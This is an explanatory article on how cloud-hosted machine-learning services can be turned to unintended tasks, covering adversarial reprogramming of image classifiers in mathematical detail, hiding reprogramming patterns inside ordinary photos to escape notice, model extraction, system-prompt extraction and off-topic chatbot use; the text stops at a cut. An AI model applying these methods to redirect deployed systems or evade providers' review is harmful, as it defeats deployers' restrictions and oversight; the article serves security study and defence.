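# Security risks of exposed machine-learning services: how cloud-hosted models are turned to unintended tasks through their inputs

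## What is an exposed machine-learning service, and what can its users see?

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. The fitted program is called a model. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and let outsiders use them over the internet. A user sends in a photo, recording or message and gets an answer back. An exposed service is any model that outsiders can use like this, free or for payment. The provider is the organisation that runs the model, and a query is one input sent to the service together with its answer.

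This arrangement exists mostly because training a good model is expensive, requiring a great deal of data and computing power. *CloudLeak*, a 2020 paper on model theft by Yu, Yang and colleagues, describes what each side gets. Customers pay per query for a better model than they could build themselves. Providers keep the model and its training data private, partly to protect their investment and partly because the data may contain personal information that the law forbids them to disclose.

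Users choose what to send, and the input strongly influences what a model does. They can sometimes get a model to perform an unintended task, meaning one the provider never offered it for. In adversarial reprogramming, someone computes a pattern and combines it with every input, which might make a model built to label photos recognize handwritten digits instead. Users may be able to redirect a chat assistant just by asking in plain words.

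### A photo goes through an image-labelling service

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells an image-labelling service called Rekognition. Customers' software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. To label a photo, the software sends the DetectLabels command with the photo attached as a JPEG or PNG file.

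The model receives the photo as a long list of numbers. Rekognition's internals are private, but public networks show the general pattern. VGG19, which Yu and colleagues used in their experiments, takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A neural network passes such a list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own numbers, called weights, sums the products, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list *x* into σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants and σ is the simple rule. VGG19 has 19 layers with weights. A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Its last layer produces one number per label, which the software converts into a confidence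 score.

The weights come from training. The developers measure how wrong the network's answers are on examples with known labels, then compute the gradient of that error, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. They shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat this many times. Once the service is running, the weights normally stay fixed. Anyone who knows them can use the same calculus to compute how much a given score would change if each *pixel* of an input image changed slightly. Many attacks on image models start from this calculation.

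AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page gives the example of a photo of a lighthouse by the sea, for which the command returns the labels lighthouse (98.5 confidence), rock (79.2) and sea (75.1). The scores add up to far more than 100 because each label is scored separately. For a photo of a tulip, the labels flower, plant and tulip all score 99.1. The response can also include broader categories for each label, boxes marking where common objects are, and the model's version number, but it contains no weights or gradients.

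According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, labelling costs $0.001 per photo for the first million photos in a month, and the rate falls in steps to $0.00025 beyond 35 million. A customer who labels 2.5 million photos in a month pays $2,200. Since July 2025, new customers have received up to $200 in credit, enough to label 200,000 photos at the highest rate.

### A message goes through a support chatbot

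A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Because the reply is not limited to a fixed list of labels, the same model can discuss a refund, translate a letter or write a program.

A chatbot usually involves more parties than a photo service. The provider hosts the model, and a business, called the deployer, builds a product on it, such as a support chatbot for its customers. The user is whoever types into the chat window. The deployer shapes the model's behaviour with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see.

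*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of a chat with a financial assistant. The system prompt is "You are a helpful financial assistant. Be concise." A user asks for the net income of a company named ACME in the first quarter of 2020, and the model replies that it was $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. The user then asks for "their" operating cash flow. The model needs the earlier exchange to interpret "their", so the deployer's software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new question and some documents it has just retrieved on ACME's results into a single text, which it sends to the model. The model's reply then appears in the chat window.

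The model is therefore only one component of the product. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists others that such a system may have, including a user interface, databases, and modules that process the model's input and output. A deployer can put checks in any of these. Inside the model, the deployer's instructions are separated much less firmly from the user's. Providers try to give the deployer's instructions priority, but both arrive as text in one stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

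The system prompt does not reliably stay hidden either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments that used a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation. These requests recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

### What users can and cannot see

How much a user learns from a query depends on the form of the answer. The most informative form is a score for every label the model has. Rekognition can come fairly close to this. By default it omits labels that score below 55, but a customer can lower the limit to zero and receive up to 1,000 labels. Google's image service also returns scores, such as 0.873 for the label "Street" in a sample answer from Google Cloud. In 2020, Yu and colleagues examined image services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai and found that all five returned confidence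 scores.

Some services give answers that are coarser than a numerical score. Older documentation for Google's image software, reproduced in ActiveState's *Package vision*, lists ratings such as "possible" and "very likely". The least detailed answer is a single label with no score. Chatbots return free text, and some language-model APIs add each token's log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Some of these APIs also let the caller make chosen tokens more or less likely.

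These differences matter to anyone searching for an input by trial and error. Suppose a user changes a few pixels in the lighthouse photo and the score for "lighthouse" drops from 98.46 to 98.41. The user learns that this change lowers the score and can change the photo further in the same direction. If the service had returned only the word "lighthouse" both times, the user would have learned almost nothing and had to keep altering the photo until the label changed.

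Nearly all customers of a commercial service have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, layers or gradients. White-box access means full knowledge of the model's weights and structure, which allows a person to compute gradients exactly. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and use "gray-box" for intermediate cases, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. Researchers experimenting on their own copy of a model usually have white-box access, so their success does not establish that a customer could do the same to a commercial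 service.

White-box and black-box access are not entirely separate. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone white-box access to those models. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can use an open model to compute a hostile text and then try it on a closed model, which sometimes works.

### How an unintended task differs from other abuses

Much of the research on attacks through inputs began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. For a classifier *f* and a photo *x*, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*). Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that models misclassified as speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom face-recognition systems misidentified.

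In all these cases the attacker wants the model to make an error, whereas someone who sets it an unintended task wants a *correct* answer to a question the service was not meant to answer. For example, a user who persuades a bank's support chatbot to write a computer program wants the program to work. Adversarial reprogramming uses the mathematics of adversarial examples for this purpose, but it needs one pattern that works across a set of inputs and a rule for reading the model's labels as answers to the new question.

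Model extraction, or copying the model, is a separate abuse. An attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a substitute that behaves in much the same way. Yu and colleagues did this against the five commercial services named above. They report needing about 3,000 queries for models with about 200 million weights, where an earlier method of similar accuracy had used about 66,000. The attacker can then run the substitute without paying the provider any further, whereas someone who uses a service for an unintended task has no copy and must keep querying the service.

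An attacker may also steal an access key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer to the provider. The thief can then use the service at the customer's expense, quite possibly for exactly the work the provider sells. This is a failure of account security and does not depend on how the model responds to its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

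Exhausting a service means making it slow, costly or unavailable for others. One method is to flood it with requests, which is why AWS returns an error to customers who exceed their limit. A subtler method is the energy-latency attack, in which an attacker with only black-box access designs inputs that force the model to do as much computation as possible. Unlike someone who uses the model for an unintended task, this attacker has no use for its answers.

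Real cases can combine several of these abuses. A person might use a stolen key to run a forbidden task, or to run a harmless one in such volume that other customers notice. The distinctions are still useful because a remedy for one abuse may not stop another. Replacing a stolen key, for example, does not change what a legitimate customer can get the model to do.

### Where the NIST taxonomy puts misuse of a system's purpose

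In NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance meant to give the field a common vocabulary, Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. For predictive systems they recognise three attacker goals: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. For generative systems they add a fourth, "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use.

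This taxonomy has no separate category for adversarial reprogramming of a photo classifier. The nearest is the integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to perform badly at its intended objectives and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. That definition could cover a photo labeller whose answer "sea" now stands for the digit seven. But most of the attacks listed under it are attempts to cause wrong answers, and the taxonomy does not cite the 2018 paper in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues introduced reprogramming. An image-service provider who used the taxonomy as a checklist could easily miss the problem.

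Chatbots fit misuse enablement better, but only in part, because the term requires a restriction for the user to get around. Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts and safety training among the possible restrictions. If a support chatbot's system prompt tells it to decline anything unrelated to banking, a user who gets it to write a computer program has circumvented a restriction. The two-sentence prompt in the ACME example has no such instruction, so a user who simply asks that chatbot for the same program isn't circumventing anything, even though the deployer is paying for work it never meant to offer.

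The previous edition, NIST (2024), had a category closer to this issue, called "abuse violations", in which an attacker repurposes a system's intended use for their own ends. But it tied that definition to indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads, and its main examples were fraud, malware and manipulation. The definition didn't cover an ordinary user who types an off-topic request into a chat window either.

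## Why misuse someone else's model?

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) gave two main reasons why someone might set a model an unintended task. The most direct is to take the provider's computing power for their own work. The other, which they saw as a major danger, is to use the service for work that breaks the provider's code of ethics.

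An attacker might use someone else's model to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites set to keep automated programs out, such as picking the pictures that contain traffic lights. The attacker would compute a pattern that makes the image classifier behind a cloud photo service solve the puzzles, then use the answers to open accounts for sending spam. The photo service would supply the computing, and its owner would unknowingly help spammers. This scenario is hypothetical. The researchers who proposed it experimented only on downloaded image classifiers, with white-box access, and made them count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small photos into ten categories.

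"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" mentions, in passing, turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. An attacker would mainly want the assistant's access, since it may be able to read its owner's messages or send new ones.

### Earlier ways of borrowing a computer

Elsayed and colleagues describe reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing, which researchers at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated in 2001. They got web servers in North America, Europe and Asia to solve parts of a logic puzzle just by sending them messages.

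The trick relies on a routine check for damaged messages. The sender cuts a message into blocks of 16 bits, adds them up and attaches a number derived from the total, called a checksum. The receiving computer repeats the addition and discards the message if the result does not match. The puzzle had 16 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, so there were 65,536 candidate solutions. Some conditions required exactly one of two unknowns to be 1, so the two had to add up to 1. Others required both to be 1, so they had to add up to 2. The researchers therefore knew the total for a correct solution before finding one. They attached the checksum for that total to every message and put a different candidate in each. The servers discarded wrong candidates as damaged. A correct one passed the check and reached the web server software, which could not interpret it and sent back an error message, so any reply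 meant that the candidate was a solution.

Nobody broke into the servers, which were only following the internet's rules. But the method was useless in practice, because sending and receiving each message took hundreds of machine cycles, and the server did only a few additions in return. Borrowing a computer is worthwhile only if it saves more work than the borrowing takes.

Reprogramming can do better on this test. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found the pattern only has to add it to each input and translate the label that comes back, while the target network does most of the computing. But finding the pattern also takes a lot of computing. To make one of their networks count squares, the researchers ran 100,000 training steps on four graphics processors, with 50 images per processor at each step, for a total of 20 million images. An attacker would have to use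 the finished pattern more than 20 million times to save more computing than the training used, and a short conventional program could count the squares anyway.

The same paper compares reprogrammed networks to "weird machines". *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) uses this term for unexpected computing abilities inside a program that an attacker can control with carefully made inputs. In a classic attack, the attacker sends a program more text than it has set aside memory for. The excess overwrites the address where the program was going to continue, so the program jumps to a place the attacker chose. Attackers later found that they could chain together pieces of code already in the target instead of supplying their own, so the input in effect became a program that the target ran.

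An attacker who reprograms a network controls only what the network computes and gains no access to the computer it runs on. But the attacker needs no memory error or other bug, because the network still multiplies and adds exactly as its designers intended.

Bratus and colleagues argue that a successful attack always shows that someone had wrong assumptions about what a system can compute. The operator of a photo service, for example, could easily but wrongly assume that a model trained to label photos can do nothing else.

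### What hiding the layers changes

Keeping a model's layers secret prevents outsiders from reusing it in the usual way, through transfer learning. To adapt a trained network to a new task, developers can adjust its weights or train a small classifier on the outputs of its inner layers. Transfer learning often works well because the early layers of image networks tend to pick out simple features, such as edges and stripes, that are useful for many tasks. Both methods require access that most commercial services withhold.

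If the service computes a function *f*, a customer can choose the input *x* and decide how to interpret the answer *f*(*x*), but cannot change *f* or look inside it. But hiding *f* does not make it simpler. An input pattern that turns a photo classifier into a digit reader works equally well whether or not the user can see the network's layers, because the network does the same arithmetic either way.

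Keeping the weights secret does make such a pattern harder to find. A customer without them has to estimate gradients by sending queries, or compute a pattern on a similar open model and hope that it carries over. This may not raise the cost much. Shepherd, reviewing reprogramming research for the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a team that reprogrammed two commercial image services for less than $24.

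Hiding a model's layers is even less of an obstacle to misuse with a chatbot, because the user asks for the new task in plain words and needs no gradients. It doesn't change the model's abilities or any restrictions around it, which determine what users can get the model to do.

### When unintended use is theft

"Theft", the word Elsayed and colleagues use for taking computing power, is a poor description of misuse on a service that charges for each query, because the customer pays for the computing. At Rekognition's highest rate, a customer who sends 1,000 photos carrying a digit-reading pattern pays $1, the same as for 1,000 ordinary photos, and AWS does about the same amount of work. AWS might still object to the purpose, or might have preferred to sell the customer a more expensive product.

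An attacker with white-box access has even less reason to steal computing time, because anyone who has a network's weights can run it on their own computer, as Elsayed and colleagues did.

"Theft" is a better word for this misuse when someone other than the misuser pays. A provider may give access away, as AWS does with its credits for new customers, or charge a flat fee, in which case the heaviest users can cost it more than they pay. A company that deploys a support chatbot may pay for everything its customers type into it. The captcha scenario would be theft if the photo service labelled its users' pictures without charging for each one.

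There is some evidence that people go to trouble for free access. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, in which people open several accounts to exploit free trials. Singh is a Stripe executive, and Stripe sells tools against this abuse, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The figure also does not distinguish between tasks, and many of these people may want the service the company offers without paying for it.

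Singh's underlying point about costs is sound. One more user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, but an AI company has to compute every answer afresh, so a free user who asks for a lot of text costs somebody money, though perhaps not much.

### What an off-topic request costs a deployer

For *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), the IT management site CIO.com got Amazon's chatbot to do an off-topic task. Nik Kale, a security specialist, told the site that a normal support exchange, such as a question about an order, takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short Python program easily takes more than 2,000. Kale calls this roughly a tenfold increase in cost per session, although 2,000 is only about seven times 300.

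A small number of off-topic requests can account for a large part of the bill. If a fraction *p* of sessions are off-topic and each costs *k* times as much as a normal one, their share of the total cost is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 5%, the share is 34% if *k* is 10 and 27% if *k* is 7. Industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia gave CIO.com a similar estimate, saying that 5% to 8% of traffic could consume a quarter or more of the spending.

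But when the bill is small, raising it by a third adds little. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100,000 sessions a month and its deployer pays $5 per million tokens. If every session used 250 tokens, the monthly bill would be $125. If 5% of the sessions used 2,000 tokens instead, it would be about $169. A company with that many customer conversations is unlikely to notice the extra $44.

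Kale's token counts are rough estimates and may leave out the system prompt and retrieved documents sent to the model with each message, as in the ACME example. If these add 1,000 tokens to every exchange, the comparison becomes 1,250 tokens against 3,000, and the off-topic request costs only 2.4 times as much. But a long coding session could cost far more than Kale's figure, because the model has to reprocess the whole conversation at every turn.

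The contract determines who bears the cost. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO.com that most large organisations either have flat-rate plans or run their own models, and doubted that this kind of misuse would "break the bank". Under a flat-rate plan, the provider bears the extra cost. A company that runs its own model gives up some of its computing capacity.

### Why not just use a free model?

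Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group raised a simpler objection in the same article. He said that someone who wants free code can open a free ChatGPT account, and that a company's support chatbot is "probably the worst tool for this". Kale replied that free assistants soon limit complex requests, while support chatbots have no rate limit and run far more capable models. That may be true of some chatbots, but each deployer chooses the model and the usage limits. A shop whose chatbot mainly answers questions about orders and opening hours has good reason to pick a small, cheap model and cap its use.

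Users can also avoid providers by running an open model on their own computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, so anyone with such a card can get roughly last year's best performance while paying only for electricity.

Paid access is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

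The exact rate at which prices fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They find that prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a level of performance first appears, and that the rate drops to 4.7-fold two years later. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even the lowest of these rates would make a 2,000-token answer hardly worth stealing within a few years. The deployer's loss per answer shrinks at the same pace, unless the deployer keeps moving to newer, more expensive models. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a commentary on the CIO.com report, suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving their customers.

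### Which motives survive

Saving money is a weak motive for someone who only occasionally queries a model. It is stronger for someone who can collect free access in bulk, because fractions of a cent add up over millions of requests. It is also stronger for someone who wants the newest models, which open models have not yet matched and whose prices have had little time to fall.

Price matters much less when the motive is to do forbidden work. A provider that knew what a spammer was doing would refuse at any price, so the spammer gains by disguising the task or writing prompts that get around the model's refusals. Open models weaken this motive too, since a person who runs a model at home needs no provider's permission, but only for tasks that open models can already do. Cheap models make no difference to an attacker who wants to spy on a particular person through that person's assistant,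 because no other model has access to the person's messages.

Some motives have little to do with theft or harm. A paying customer may want to adapt a good model to a task for which they have little training data, as in the $24 experiment with medical images. Other people make a shop's chatbot write code because they already have its chat window open or because they enjoy it. They save almost no money this way, so a cheaper alternative gives them little reason to stop.

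## How can an input alone give an image classifier a new task?

People who want to use a photo classifier for another task control only the picture they send and how they interpret the returned label. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed that this can be enough to make a network count squares or read digits. They assumed the attacker had white-box access, which ordinary customers of a commercial service do not have.

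Suppose the classifier computes a function *f*, and the attacker wants to compute a different function *g*, such as one that counts the squares in a small picture *x̃*. The attacker needs an input transformation *t*, which turns *x̃* into an image that *f* accepts, and a label mapping *r*, which translates the label from *f* into an answer to the new question. The attacker wants *r*(*f*(*t*(*x̃*))) to equal *g*(*x̃*) for as many pictures as possible. Both steps could be elaborate, but an attacker who put enough work into them might as well solve the new task directly. Elsayed and colleagues kept them very simple. Their input transformation puts the small picture in the middle of a large image and fills the border with a computed pattern, the adversarial program. Their label mapping is a fixed list, in which "tiger shark" might mean four squares.

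### Putting a frame around the picture

The target networks had learned to classify photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted under 1,000 labels, many of them animals. The researchers gave them images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, all rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The attacker's image is

X_adv = X̃ + tanh(W ⊙ M)

where:

- X̃ is the small picture *x̃* placed at the centre of a full-size image that is zero everywhere else;
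- W is an array of the same size, 299 × 299 × 3, holding the numbers the attacker adjusts;
- M is a mask, with 0 where the small picture sits and 1 everywhere else;
- ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry;
- tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0.46 and 3 becomes 0.995.

The term tanh(W ⊙ M) is the adversarial program. It is zero where the small picture is, because M is zero there and tanh(0) is 0. X̃ is zero everywhere else, so adding the two puts a coloured frame around the picture. The tanh keeps every value in the frame within the range of an ordinary photo.

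Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the pattern easier to look at, and the method also works when the pattern and picture overlap. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post from July 2018, repeated the experiment on a smaller network, ResNet-18, with and without overlap. A frame around handwritten digits gave 96.81% accuracy. Enlarging the digits and combining them with the pattern gave 97.87%, after fewer rounds of training.

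### Teaching a network to count squares

The simplest of the 2018 tasks was counting squares. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black borders. Each square measured 9 by 9 pixels, so the picture had 16 possible positions for them. The attacker can adjust all (299² − 36²) × 3 = 264,315 colour values in the frame around the picture.

The researchers used the first ten labels on ImageNet's list as answers. "Tench" stood for one square, "goldfish" for two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. The labels are unrelated to the numbers, so the attacker could pick any other ten, or let several labels stand for the same answer.

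Finding a good frame is an optimisation problem much like training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only W changes. The attacker needs a supply of pictures whose correct answers are already known. For each one, the quantity to make small is

−log P(ℓ(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct answer, ℓ(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and P(ℓ(y) | X_adv) is the probability the network gives that label for the attacker's image. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the weight of this sum. The second term discourages extreme values in W, to reduce the risk that the frame works only on the training pictures. In the counting experiments λ was 0.01.

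For a picture with four squares, the first term is 6.9 (using natural logarithms) if the network gives "tiger shark" a probability of 0.001. The term falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99. The network's 1,000 probabilities add up to 1, so raising the one for "tiger shark" lowers the combined probability of the other labels, including the 990 that have no meaning in the new task.

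An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of this quantity with respect to every value in W and use it to lower the quantity step by step. The researchers did this with Adam, a standard optimisation method, and reduced the size of the steps as training went on. Each step used a batch of 80 or 200 pictures, depending on the network. Averaging over a batch matters because every picture has to share the same frame, so a change that helps with one picture of four squares but makes pictures of seven squares worse will soon be reversed.

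### What the attacker and the network each compute

After training, the attacker stores the frame. To count the squares in a new picture, the attacker copies the picture's 3,888 colour values into the middle of the frame and submits the result. The network processes this image as it would any other, passing 268,203 numbers through all its layers and producing 1,000 probabilities. If "tiger shark" has the highest probability, the attacker looks it up in the list of ten labels and finds that it means "four".

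The attacker does not need to count the squares beforehand. In an ordinary targeted attack, which forces one particular wrong label, the attacker chooses the output for each input. To get "tiger shark" for every picture with four squares that way, the attacker would first have to count the squares, which is the task the model is meant to do.

The network can return a label outside the list. If it returns "jigsaw puzzle", an attacker who sees only the top label has no answer, but one who sees all the scores can ignore the 990 for labels outside the list and take the highest of the remaining ten.

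### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each combination of network and task. The tasks were counting squares and classifying images from two standard collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photos, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten categories such as airplanes, birds and trucks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and each network's accuracy on its original job. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are for test images not used in training.

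| Network | ImageNet (original task) | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |

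The counting scores are the weakest evidence that a program can handle new inputs, although they look the most impressive. There are only 58,650 ways to place between one and ten identical squares in 16 positions, and training used millions of randomly drawn pictures, so nearly all of the 100,000 test pictures must have appeared in training. The scores still show that a frame can make a network sort tens of thousands of pictures by a property it was never trained to report.

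Handwritten digits are a better test because people write the same digit differently. Accuracy on new digits was almost the same as on the training digits (97.5% against 97.8% for Inception V3), so the programs had not just memorised examples. A version of Inception V3 hardened against adversarial examples did just as well.

Others have also reproduced the result. Shepherd notes that the original researchers never released their code but told reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease", and that several other implementations have since appeared on GitHub. The 96.81% in *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* came from one of these independent attempts, which used ten arbitrary labels to stand for the digits. The claim that the attack is easy applies to attackers who have the model's weights.

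### Why the photo results were so modest

On CIFAR-10, the reprogrammed networks were right at most about two thirds of the time. That is far better than the 10% expected from guessing, but poor for networks that had already learned to distinguish hundreds of kinds of animals and objects. Elsayed and colleagues put it near the level of a typical fully connected network, a simple design without the features that make modern image networks good at pictures. An attacker using such a program in the captcha scenario would often fail.

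Too little training doesn't seem to explain the limited accuracy. The researchers ran 300,000 steps for each CIFAR-10 program, with 180 or 300 images at each step, depending on the network. Memorising examples wasn't the main problem either, since accuracy was only 60% to 73% even on the training photos. They left open whether no frame could have done much better or whether better frames existed and the optimisation failed to find them.

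Later experiments point to a third cause, the arbitrary list of ten labels. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* first got 61.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such a list. It then ran the training photos through ResNet-18 without a program and assigned each ImageNet label to the class whose photos received it most often. For example, "goldfish" would mean "bird" if the network gave that label to more birds than trucks, airplanes or anything else. With all 1,000 labels assigned this way, a newly trained program reached 67.63%.

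The gain is much larger when the attacker uses the scores as well as the labels. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reading the output of a ResNet-18 with a frame around the picture. Choosing ten labels at random, as in the 2018 method, gives 63.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method gives 86.2%. It computes ten new scores from the network's 1,000 raw scores, *z*, with the formula ω*z* + *b*, where ω is a table of 10 × 1,000 numbers and *b* holds ten constants. The method calculates ω and *b* from the average scores for each category in the training photos, giving most weight to differences between the averages that are large compared with the variation within a category. The same procedure gets 95.3% on ResNeXt-101, a larger network trained on Instagram photos.

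Li and colleagues left the frame untrained for these results, and adjusting it for 20 rounds instead brought no improvement on CIFAR-10. So for photos of birds and trucks, most of the useful information was already in the 1,000 scores, and reading only one label at a time had discarded it. It is debatable whether this still counts as giving a network a new task through its input, since the attacker does the decisive work on the output. The attacker also needs to receive all the scores.

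Training the frame still helps on some tasks. On photographs of house numbers, the untrained frame with the new readout got 72.3% on ResNet-18, slightly less than the 73.5% that a trained frame with random labels got. On ResNeXt-101 it got only 56.5%, while older methods with trained frames got about 80%. When the original scores don't separate the new categories well, the attacker has to change what the network computes.

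### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

It may seem odd that a fixed border could change how a network treats the picture inside it. Part of the explanation is in the first layer. Write A for its weights, *b* for the constants it adds, called biases, and σ for the simple rule it applies to the sums. For an input made of a picture X̃ and a program P, the layer computes

σ(A(X̃ + P) + b) = σ(AX̃ + (AP + b))

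The program therefore has the same effect as replacing the first layer's biases *b* with AP + *b*, even when the attacker cannot change the network's weights.

Adding the same program to every picture could not give a purely linear model a new task, as Elsayed and colleagues show. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are divided into the picture *x̃* and the program θ, with weights *v*₁ and *v*₂, the output is *v*₁·*x̃* + *v*₂·θ. The second term is the same for every picture, so changing θ shifts the output by the same amount whatever the picture. An attacker can use this to push the model towards always giving one answer, but can't change the weights *v*₁ that act on the picture.

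A tiny example shows what the nonlinear rule adds. Let the picture be a single number *x*, either 0 or 1, and let the program be two numbers, *p* and *q*. The network has two units and computes

max(0, x + p) − max(0, x + q)

With *p* = 0 and *q* = −1, the second unit stays at zero and the output equals *x*. Changing the values to *p* = −1 and *q* = 0 keeps the first unit at zero instead and makes the output −*x*, so the attacker has reversed the network's behaviour without changing any weights. Without the max(0, ·) rule, the output would be *p* − *q* for any *x*, and no program could make it depend on the picture.

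Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, use the same idea in a proof about two-layer networks. They divide the first-layer units into "helpful" ones, which push the output towards the right answer to the new task, and "unhelpful" ones, which push it away. They then construct a program that lowers the unhelpful units' sums, so that these units contribute less, and leaves the helpful units' sums unchanged. The program must satisfy one equation per unit and has one adjustable number per input value, so it exists if the network has no more first-layer units than input values and the units' weights are independent of each other.

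The proof covers small networks with random weights and a simple two-category task, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not explain the accuracy of a large image network. In a large network, each unit in the first layer typically receives only a small patch of the image, so a unit over the middle of a digit gets no input from the frame. The digit and the frame can interact only in later layers, whose units combine information from wider areas, and nobody can tell exactly how they interact by looking at the frame.

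Ordinary adversarial examples are less demanding than reprogramming. To cause a misclassification, an attacker can treat the network as approximately linear near the original photo and push the score in the required direction. Reprogramming depends on the network's nonlinear behaviour, which this approximation leaves out.

The linear argument rules out only a useful program for a linear model. A linear model with 1,000 outputs still computes 1,000 different weighted sums of the picture, and someone who received them all could fit a new rule to them, as Li and colleagues do with deep networks. The frame would be unnecessary because the constants in that rule could supply anything it contributed.

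### Small, faint and hidden programs

Anyone who looked at the images a service receives would easily notice a digit in a large, brightly patterned frame. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested less conspicuous programs, using Inception V3 and the MNIST digits. This network had scored 97.5% with no limits on the program.

The first change was to make the program smaller. A program covering 55% of the pixels scored 96%, and one covering 24% scored 95%. With only 5% of the pixels, the program still classified 83% of the digits correctly, or roughly one error in six digits instead of one in forty.

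They then made it fainter by limiting how far the program could move any pixel value, to 10%, 6% or 3% of the full range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the 3% limit allows a change of less than eight steps, which is hard to see.

In the last set of tests they hid the digit as well, inside an ordinary photo. The attacker first scatters the digit's pixels over the whole image according to a fixed random order, so that no shape is left to recognise. Scattering costs little accuracy by itself, since programs for scrambled digits worked about as well as those for normal ones. The attacker then scales everything down and adds it to the photo:

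P_X = α tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

X_adv = clip(X_photo + P_X)

The symbols X̃, W and M mean the same as before. "Shuffle" moves the pixels into the fixed random order, which is the same for every digit and for the mask. The small number α limits how much the digit and program together can change the photo X_photo. "Clip" limits values to the range from −1 to 1. The attacker trains W with the same loss as before, and the finished images look very similar to the original photo.

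Accuracy across the faint and hidden programs ranged from 77% to 96%. Hiding a program thus lowers accuracy, but even the lowest result is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers used a simple shuffle and a randomly chosen photo, and thought that choosing either more carefully could make the hidden version more accurate and harder to detect.

The disguise is meant to fool a person who looks at one image at a time. Every digit went into the same photo, so a provider that compared a customer's queries would find thousands of nearly identical images. An attacker could use several photos instead, but would then have to find a program that works with all of them.

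### A program fits one network

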